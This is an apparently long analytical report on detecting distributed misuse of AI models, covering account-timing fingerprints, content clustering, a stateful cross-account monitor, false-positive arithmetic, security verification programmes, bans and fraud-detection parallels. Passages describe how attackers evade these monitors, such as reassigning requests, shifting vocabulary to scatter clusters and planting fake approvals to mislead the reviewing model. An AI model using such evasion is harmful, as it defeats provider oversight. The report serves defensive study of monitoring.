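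SynchroTrap looks for accounts that are active together. Accounts that split a queue of requests may instead take turns, which leaves a different pattern in the logs. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies such patterns. A dispatcher is the part of an operator's software that decides which account sends each request.

An operation might run eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends its next request from another account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the number busy at once never exceeds eight and stays close to it, because a program that finishes on one account soon starts on another. With 40 unrelated customers, that number would vary much more.

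Khilar measures this with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the variances of the individual accounts

If the accounts are independent, R is about 1. If two accounts alternate so that exactly one is busy at any moment, the total never changes and R is 0. If both are always busy at the same moments, R is 2. Other statistics detect more specific patterns, such as a dispatcher using its accounts in a fixed order. The provider can compute all of these statistics without reading any prompts.

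Timing was most useful for expanding a cluster from a few known members. Khilar added simulated campaigns to three separate hours of real traffic from Chutes, an open platform for running AI models, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each hour. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method was scored on how well it ranked the remaining ones above unrelated accounts. For four kinds of dispatcher, it reached an AUC of 0.94 or more within 20 minutes.

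A good ranking can still produce a poor list of suspects, because there are so many accounts outside the campaign. In laboratory tests, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign actually had, and 29 to 100 percent of them belonged to it, depending on the dispatcher. Expansion did not work for a group of agents that kept one account throughout each task and paused to run tools. That is a serious gap for detecting cyberattacks, because an agent breaking into a network behaves more like these agents than like a program that collects answers as fast as it can.

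Searching without any known accounts was harder. When the method scanned all the accounts, it failed to find a simulated campaign in any of the three hours. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to one model. Random assignment would almost never produce such equal shares, so the accounts very probably had a common dispatcher. But Khilar could not tell who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong.

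A legitimate company may also spread a queue of work over several accounts, and in the tests its traffic looked exactly like a campaign's. If there were ten such companies for every campaign, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone would flag innocent customers. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that other evidence already ties to misuse and not using timing for automatic enforcement.

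Timing can link accounts that payment records cannot, because an operator may buy or steal accounts that share no card, device or sign-up date and then run them all with the same software. Attackers who know about the method can evade it by assigning requests differently. In simulations with tight rate limits and few programs running at once, the best evasion reduced speed to 55 to 61 percent of the original. With looser limits, evasion barely reduced speed.

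### Comparing what the accounts ask for

The content of requests can connect accounts that share no metadata. Two accounts may target the same company, use the same set of tools or send the same standing instructions. In its February report, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

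A match between two sessions or accounts is stronger evidence of a link when the shared feature is rare. A shared list of stolen passwords would be strong evidence, because few people could have it. Shared software is weaker evidence. For example, PentAGI, a publicly available framework for offensive agents, gives everyone who downloads it much of the same scaffolding, so similar instructions may come from unrelated operators.

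Content can also connect groups that use different software. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliates appeared to have their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic grouped them by their approach and objectives, from collecting credentials to extortion. This link is looser than a shared card because independent criminals can copy a profitable method.

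Reading millions of conversations to find such resemblances is impractical, so providers automate the search. Anthropic has used Clio, its tool for finding patterns across conversations, to investigate misuse. Many systems rely on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can group texts by comparing these lists instead of exact words.

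Groups of ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company may use one template across several accounts. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a monitor can therefore pick out a campaign only when its accounts look more coordinated than any of these innocent groups in the same week.

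Khilar tested this by planting campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic. When the campaigns sent questions from a mathematics dataset, one monitor caught them in 86 percent of the weeks reserved for the final test. In earlier tests, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. Banning only the flagged accounts would leave most of the operation running.

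The monitor also flagged legitimate work. When Khilar simulated someone using three or ten accounts to test the model on a public set of mathematics questions, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 percent of weeks. It had detected a coordinated change of topic, which can have an innocent explanation.

In the main tests, the planted accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts examined. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no method that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. A more realistic proportion would be 0.05 percent, or 50 accounts among 100,000.

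The results improved greatly when Khilar assumed that metadata had already identified part of the campaign. Given 30 percent of the campaign's accounts, content comparison recovered 96 to 100 percent of all of them. The test favored the method, which was given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen in hindsight. Even so, the results suggest first finding a few accounts through a payment card or a reliable classifier, then using content and timing to look for the rest.

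### A monitor that remembers other accounts

These methods mostly review minutes or weeks of past traffic. A stateful monitor uses evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts when it scores a new request, so it may be able to stop an operation in progress. Brown and colleagues built one for distributed cyberattacks. It handles each request in six steps.

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the current session and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
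2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts the session into a list of numbers.
3. **Route.** The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of sessions. If none is similar enough, the session starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre of that cluster shifts slightly towards it.
4. **Accumulate.** The system stores the session and its score with the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
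5. **Escalate.** The system calls for a closer look if the current session scores highly, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions. If neither condition holds, the request goes ahead.
6. **Read across accounts.** A language model receives the most suspicious sessions in the cluster and decides whether to allow or refuse the current request.

The routing step picks the cluster j with the largest value of e · cⱼ, where e is the embedding of the new session and cⱼ is the centre of cluster j. The system computes this value by multiplying e and cⱼ entry by entry and adding up the results. It makes one comparison per cluster, which takes far less computation than comparing the new session with every earlier session.

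Accumulation combines weak signals from several sessions. The system adds up the highest few scores in a cluster and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of individually suspicious sessions, so that many nearly harmless ones cannot trigger a review. Suppose the standard monitor refuses anything above 0.8, and four sessions from different accounts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The standard monitor would let all four through. If the threshold for the sum of the top four scores is 2.0, their total of 2.2 sends the cluster for review.

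The model that reads across accounts is instructed to give more weight to offensive steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because someone mentions a vulnerability. It is also instructed to ignore any instructions inside the transcripts, since an attacker may have written them.

Most requests never reach this model. The system added negligible delay to about 99 percent of the simulated traffic. But it has to keep text from many customers' sessions, so it could not use evidence from customers whose contracts don't allow retention.

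The researchers tested the system on 50 distributed attacks hidden among benign conversations, which were mainly recordings of programming agents and web tasks. They used either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation and repeated the test five times with fresh samples. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
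|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 benign conversations per attack conversation, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attacks than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. When both caught 85 percent of attacks, the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many legitimate conversations. It also caught attacks after about 30 percent fewer steps by the attacker's agents.

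There are still many false alarms. For 272 attack conversations, the researchers would include 27,200 benign ones, and a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent means refusing a request in about 400 of those. Even if the monitor also refused a request in every attack conversation, only about 40 percent of the conversations it interrupted would be attacks. At the setting with a 4.30 percent false-positive rate, that share would be at most 19 percent.

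The test conditions also favour the monitor in some ways. The researchers built all the attacks themselves with the same framework. They counted the type of hacking exercise they used as prohibited, although many people do such exercises to learn. The background traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt professional security testers.

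### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the system. They could see its suspicion scores and the cluster it had assigned each request to, an advantage real attackers would not normally have. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities.

Brown and colleagues found that changes in vocabulary could scatter the sessions of one attack among neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence for a review. They therefore let the system consult a set of related clusters for each request, rather than only the nearest. They also found that ambiguous sessions could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates, ranks the stored sessions by how suspicious they are and shows only the top few to the reviewing model.

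Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model by planting fake approvals or fake classifier results in their sessions. The system still caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82 percent. The other 116 show that attackers can mislead the monitor through the text it collects from them as evidence.

The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not designed it to do. People looking for a working jailbreak tend to try many versions of the same idea and often continue under a new account after a refusal. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within one conversation made little difference beyond roughly 8,000 tokens.

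Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. A likely reason is that more harmless sessions end up in the same clusters as the attack. Some score moderately and displace attack sessions from the top few, while others push innocent clusters over the threshold. To limit false alarms, the provider has to raise its thresholds, and the weak signals the method depends on then fall below them. The table does not show how large this effect is, because most of its results have different false-positive rates. But misuse on a real service is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so detection would be harder there than in either test.

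In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider cannot tell from the content of requests alone who pools the answers. A provider that can't link accounts therefore needs evidence of identity or a way to make new accounts costly.

Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks make replacement accounts harder to obtain, though an operator with stolen documents or hijacked accounts may still pass them.

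### Why investigators act on the whole network

When replacement accounts are easy to get, one operation can spread its traffic across thousands of them, as the Alibaba distillation campaign did. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's written reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

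The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Even banning thousands of accounts may therefore set an operation back only temporarily if investigators have not found the rest of the network. If Anthropic had banned accounts one at a time, the operators could have replaced the tiny fraction of capacity lost to each ban even more easily. Anthropic says it instead tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign.

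Commercial proxy services routinely open new accounts to replace banned ones. In its February report, Anthropic describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

Mapping a network takes time, and the misuse continues meanwhile. In the February case involving the Chinese company MiniMax, Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore follow the operation from data collection to launch, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Quick bans would reduce the harm but might end such observation too early. Distillation can be interrupted partway through, but an agent that is stealing files may finish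 before investigators have mapped anything. In that case, it may be better to block the dangerous session immediately and investigate its connections afterwards.

Developers also need to check what connects a network before acting on it, because different operators can use the same accounts. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. These companies appear to have used the same proxy services, so the shared accounts and addresses indicated a common supplier rather than a common operator. The large network in the February report likewise mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the campaign harder to detect.

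When several companies share a pool of accounts, the content of their requests can help separate them. The Alibaba operators added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Investigators could use that prompt to link Alibaba's requests across accounts and to distinguish them from other companies' requests within the same account. Investigators who cluster accounts by payment card and proxy may therefore need to split the clusters by content before attributing the activity to one group.

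Anthropic can ban a fraudulent account regardless of how many companies use it, but it cannot assume that Alibaba sent every request from it. Some proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. If one of those keys appears in the cluster, banning the business would punish a victim. Cancelling the key instead would cut off the operator and let the business continue with a new one.

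## False alarms, rare events and legitimate security work

The number of innocent users that a monitor flags for each attacker it catches depends largely on how rare attackers are. Many of these false alarms involve people who break into computers with permission, as a job or to learn.

### From error rates to precision

A monitor's precision depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is how common misuse is in the traffic. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, connects them:

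P(misuse | flag) = P(misuse) × P(flag | misuse) ÷ P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a flagged session is misuse, which is the monitor's precision. P(misuse) is the base rate, and P(flag | misuse) is the recall.

Flags come from two sources, real misuse and mistakes about legitimate sessions. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, correct flags make up b × r of all sessions and false ones make up (1 − b) × f. This gives:

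precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, b was 1 percent, r was 80 percent and f was about 2 percent, and the formula gives the same 29 percent. When misuse is much rarer than 1 in 100 sessions, false flags far outnumber correct ones unless f is about as small as b.

People often judge a test by its error rates and forget the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how much this matters for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson first gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

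Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector flags all of those records, its false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real.

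The longer journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, also considers how people react to the alarms they receive. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Low precision may therefore also lower recall, because reviewers stop taking the monitor's flags seriously.

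Later researchers had the same problem with machine learning. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of about 1 in 100, with rare exceptions as low as 1 in 1,000.

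### A hundred campaigns among ten million conversations

Suppose a provider handles 10 million benign conversations and 100 malicious campaigns, and its monitor has the 85 percent recall and 4.3 percent false-positive rate that Brown and colleagues measured for one setting of their stateful monitor. It would catch 85 campaigns and flag 430,000 benign conversations, about 5,000 for every campaign it catches.

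The table shows what happens if the provider reduces the false-positive rate and somehow keeps the same recall.

| False-positive rate | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.3% | 85 | 430,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.05% | 85 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 0.001% | 85 | 100 | 46% |

These figures count each campaign as one correct flag. If every campaign led to ten flagged conversations, precision in the first row would still be only about 0.2 percent.

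At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, human review becomes realistic. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, 1,000 false flags take about 83 hours to review, while 430,000 take nearly 36,000 hours. But more than nine flags in ten are still wrong, so banning accounts automatically would be unwise. Catching all 100 campaigns would raise precision only from 7.8 to 9.1 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 118,000, close to the figure Axelsson calculated for a small network in 1999.

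In practice, the provider could not lower the monitor's false-positive rate without also lowering its recall. When Brown and colleagues reduced their monitor's false-positive rate from 4.30 to 1.47 percent, its recall fell from 85 to about 66 percent. The third row of the table would require a false-positive rate almost 150 times lower than 1.47 percent.

Unflagged conversations look reassuring for a similar reason. In the first row, more than 99.999 percent of them are benign, but 99.999 percent of all traffic was benign to begin with, so a provider could report nearly the same figure without a monitor.

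The 100 campaigns are an assumption, since no provider publishes the real base rate. They are still far rarer than the attacks in research tests. Brown and colleagues used at most 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, while the example has 100,000 for each campaign. Researchers have good reason to make attacks more common, because a test with a realistic attack rate would need an enormous amount of background data to include even a few. But precision from such a test does not carry over to a real service, even if the background traffic is realistic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when a test makes attacks more common than they really are. The paper recommends comparing detectors only at tolerable false-positive rates and reporting how much work the false alarms would cause.

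### Why a second review helps less than it seems

A provider can have a second reviewer, such as a larger model or a person, check every flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose the reviewer wrongly condemns 1 percent of ordinary conversations and recognises 95 percent of attacks. It seems natural to multiply the two sets of error rates:

- the combined false-positive rate is 4.3 percent × 1 percent = 0.043 percent, or 4,300 innocent conversations;
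- the combined recall is 85 percent × 95 percent = about 81 percent.

This would remove 99 percent of the false flags at a cost of about four campaigns. But multiplying is valid only if the two stages make their mistakes independently. The correct calculation for the false positives is:

combined rate = f₁ × P(second stage flags | innocent and flagged by the first stage)

The second factor applies to conversations that the first stage has already wrongly flagged, which are not a random sample. Suppose 30,000 of the 430,000 are legitimate security work, and the reviewer also finds half of those suspicious. That leaves 15,000 false flags from security work and 4,000 from the other 400,000 conversations, for a total of 19,000. This is more than four times the first estimate, and nearly four-fifths of the people affected work or study in security.

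Shared judgement has the opposite effect on recall. The attacks the first stage catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the second stage may confirm more than 95 percent of them. The second stage cannot recover attacks that the first one missed.

Stages that use similar models are especially likely to share mistakes. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety instructions both to score single sessions and to read across accounts. They measured the 4.3 percent on the complete system, so it already includes any shared errors, but multiplying separate estimates for the two stages could have given a much lower figure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the classifiers the company uses for detection and enforcement are Claude models, either fine-tuned or given special instructions. A second Claude model might therefore repeat some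 of the first one's errors.

A human reviewer may catch an error that two models share, but not if the transcript itself is ambiguous. The reviewer then needs other evidence, such as a contract with the company whose systems the agent is testing.

### Work that looks the same for attackers and defenders

Many false alarms occur because harmless requests happen to be worded suspiciously, and developers can reduce them by training the monitor on more examples. Dual-use work is harder to handle because penetration testers, vulnerability researchers and security students need an agent to make the same tool calls an attacker would. A monitor that reads only the session may be unable to distinguish these users from attackers.

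The providers' rules depend on facts that often don't appear in the session. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond what was authorised. Users can also falsely claim permission, as the GTG-1002 operators did.

An example from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate security work from an attack by the prompt alone. The user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and for a file documenting it. OpenAI presents this as a defensive task, checking that a repair works in an environment the user is authorised to test. But the user mentions neither the repair nor the authorisation, and an attacker could send the same prompt. By default, GPT-5.5's safeguards flag the chat, and the user sees a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for trusted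 access.

A session can also be dangerous when the user means no harm. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally creates an exploit that can spread between machines. Their risk score would still mark the session as worth attention, so a high score does not prove malicious intent.

Even a genuine record of security work doesn't prove that a user is legitimate. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker, linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to researchers who report flaws responsibly. If the claim is true, payment records from a respected bounty platform would have supported the attacker in posing as a legitimate researcher.

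A monitor can have a low average false-positive rate and still often flag legitimate security work, because such work is rare. Suppose 1 percent of the 10 million benign conversations involve legitimate security work, and the monitor flags 7 percent of those, the rate Kramár and colleagues measured for their selected probe on legitimate security questions. Suppose it also flags 0.01 percent of the rest. It then makes 7,000 false flags among the 100,000 security conversations and 990 among the other 9.9 million. The overall false-positive rate is only 0.08 percent, but nearly nine in ten false flags fall on people who defend computer systems or are learning to.

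### Biology cases in which intent stayed uncertain

Biology poses the same difficulty, and the stakes are higher. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of researchers whose work could have supported either biological weapons or ordinary medicine. Anthropic withheld their names and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, then select the versions that made live animals sickest. Such work could contribute to vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even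 though the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges.

In another case, a researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and wrote software to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the catalogue also included molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis, so the same software could have been used to design harmful compounds.

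More questions might not have resolved these cases, because an honest scientist may not know a programme's purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed that their work was basic or defensive science.

Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. It said the venom researcher and another who was redesigning toxins had used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. A provider can establish a user's location more easily than their intentions, so Anthropic could act under this rule without deciding whether the research was hostile. The rule would also apply to a harmless scientist in the same place. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

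The bans also did not end the research. In the chikungunya case, the operators of the platform the researchers used regained access within days, and the work continued.

Whether these bans count as false positives depends on what the provider is trying to detect. They may be correct about location but provide little evidence about weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm in such areas, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

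### Responses short of a ban

A provider that is unsure whether a session is malicious can choose a response that does less damage if the flag is wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this choice for conventional intrusion detection. Acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes that the defender wait before acting on an alarm. An AI provider could do the same when nothing suggests that a theft is already under way.

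The developers of the malicious-command detector, by contrast, would rather accept more false positives and employ analysts to sort through them than risk missing an attack. This makes sense for a company that monitors its own computers, because a false alarm mostly takes up an analyst's time. A false alarm at an AI provider may also interrupt a customer's work.

According to OpenAI, its intermediate responses include blocking a request, slowing it down, sending it to a different model and having the model decline to help. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, suggests that programmers whose requests were wrongly rerouted report the error from within Codex, reword anything that sounds like an attack, or apply for trusted access if their work regularly involves security. Rewording may get a legitimate user past a mistaken flag, but an attacker can do the same, so a provider that encourages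 it will miss some malicious requests it would otherwise have caught.

Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on how much prohibited activity appears across the whole account. A single mistake therefore has less effect, but a company with many users can receive a warning because of what a few of them do. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can then request a review.

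### Access for verified professionals

Graded responses limit the damage from a false flag but don't make the flag more accurate. To flag dual-use work more accurately, a provider needs evidence from outside the session. Anthropic and OpenAI now collect some of this evidence in advance by verifying security professionals.

Verification divides users into groups with different base rates of misuse. If misuse is rarer among verified professionals, the provider can relax its monitors for them. Moving their work out of the general traffic also makes flags there more reliable. In the example with 7,000 false flags on security work, moving four-fifths of that work into a verified programme would leave 1,400 false flags outside it. The benefit depends on keeping attackers out of the programme, and the relaxed rules give them a reason to try to join.

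In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a programme with one level of access, which lifted blocks on high-risk dual-use work but never on prohibited uses. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced that single level with three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
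| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

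Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access need evidence of their work. A testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference with confidential details removed. Company teams that test their employer's systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

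That confirmation addresses whether the work is authorised, which Anthropic often can't tell from a session alone. But it is a general promise that the team makes when it applies, so Anthropic would still have to take the team's word that a particular scan next month has approval.

A penetration-testing firm must apply for a second approval to use Claude in work for customers, because the basic grant covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and customers may receive only the finished results.

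Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse within the programme, though some organisations are exempt. By default, people must be able to review the automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to exempt customers.

OpenAI launched its equivalent in February 2026 alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue adapts the safeguards on general models to defensive work, and Daybreak Red lets users do work such as authorised testing with models that OpenAI trains specifically for cybersecurity.

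A criminal who can't pass an identity check might steal a verified user's account, and both providers try to make this harder. OpenAI requires individual members to register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys in the programme. OpenAI says verification works alongside its other safeguards and acknowledges that verification will not prevent all misuse.

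Some legitimate users will not get access, even though they have done nothing suspicious. OpenAI rejects applicants whose identity check shows they are under 18, which excludes younger students, and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access.

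### Bans, appeals and complaints

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans and successful appeals. The table combines counts from the company's *Platform Security* (2025), its January 2026 update and the latest edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (July 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
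| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The counts do not show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

The ban and appeal figures also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate for cyber monitors, because they cover bans for every reason, including using Claude from an unsupported country. About 3.5 percent of bans were appealed in each period. The bans that weren't appealed include fraudulent accounts that nobody would defend and innocent users who gave up or opened a new account. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal. Above all, the figures leave out blocked requests, which are probably a more common problem for security researchers than bans.

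*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a ban that may have been mistaken affected a business. According to the post, Anthropic banned the whole organisation without giving a reason, and its administrators could no longer see their usage or bills. The company's work involved agriculture, and the poster wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. Anthropic had not answered several attempts to contact it. This is only one side of the story, and the ban may have had another cause, but without an explanation the company had no way to avoid repeating whatever led to it.

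In July, Anthropic said it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants to its verification programme and to block some approved users' legitimate work, and that it was trying to reduce both errors. In September, Anthropic (2026) told a blocked user who worked in defensive security to check first that they were using the approved account and that the approval covered the task. If so, the user could submit the details through a special form, and staff would review the block. Anthropic also uses these reports to refine the safeguards. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and banned users can appeal, although Anthropic warns that replies are currently slower than normal.

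OpenAI removed some individual members from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification checks. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI's support staff can help with technical problems, but they can't overturn a failed verification or tell applicants what the checks found.

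## Lessons from fraud and money-laundering detection

Banks were dealing with rare offenders and wrongly blocked customers long before AI providers were, and they use two separate systems. Card-fraud detection looks for payments that the cardholder did not make. Software scores each payment almost immediately, and cardholders soon report the frauds it missed. Money-laundering monitoring looks for customers disguising the source of criminal money. Bank staff review accounts after the money has moved and report suspicious activity to the state, but they rarely learn whether they were right.

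Banks get different feedback on fraud and money laundering because the victims are different. When a thief uses a customer's card, the customer notices the payment and wants the money back, so the bank learns about the fraud and the exact loss. When a customer launders money, nobody has a reason to complain to the bank, because the customer ordered the transfers and the victims of the original crime may not know where the money went.

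For an AI provider, detecting misuse is usually more like detecting money laundering than card fraud, because the victim may not alert the provider. A company whose files an agent has stolen may have no account with the provider and may not know which model the agent used. Stolen API keys are an exception, since the key's owner may notice an unexpected bill and complain. Providers' real-time monitors do, however, work much like card-fraud software.

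A 2002 review of fraud detection by the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand covered techniques for detecting card and telephone fraud, money laundering and computer intrusion, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010).

### How a card payment gets its score

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one in daily commercial use. When someone tries to pay, the system first checks basic details such as the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Blocking rules then reject clearly fraudulent requests, such as a payment through an unsecured website. These rules must work within milliseconds and must rarely stop a genuine customer, so they are simple and ignore the cardholder's history. Any payment that passes them goes through.

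The system keeps examining the payment after authorising it, taking into account the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. Investigators write rules that give high scores to suspicious combinations. Many are velocity rules, which concern how quickly things happen. In one example, a payment scores 0.95 if the card's previous payment was made on another continent less than an hour earlier.

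Investigators can easily understand and change such rules, but each rule uses only a few details and catches only a type of fraud that someone has already noticed. A learned model can combine many more details. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies a payment by a series of tests on its features. Only about 0.2 percent of the payments were fraudulent, so a tree could be right 99.8 percent of the time by labelling every payment genuine. To prevent this, the researchers trained each tree on all the fraudulent payments and a roughly equal number of randomly chosen genuine ones.

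Investigators then phone the cardholders behind the highest scores. If a payment was fraudulent, the investigators block the card and check its other recent payments. They therefore often accept the loss of one payment to prevent the next.

Fixed limits on request speed would help an AI provider little, because legitimate agents also send requests far faster than a person could. Comparing an account with its own past is more promising. If an account has written marketing copy for a year and then starts scanning networks, the change deserves attention, even if the same scan would be ordinary for a security firm. The change may mean that someone has stolen the account's key.

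### Setting the threshold by cost

A bank still has to decide how high a score justifies blocking a payment. A common rule is to block it when the expected loss exceeds the cost of a wrong block:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss if the payment is fraudulent, and C is the cost of blocking a genuine payment. Suppose a $400 payment has a 4 percent chance of being fraudulent, and a wrong block costs the bank $10 in support calls and lost business. The expected loss from allowing the payment is 0.04 × $400 = $16, so the bank should block it. If the payment were $100, the expected loss would be $4, and the bank should let it through.

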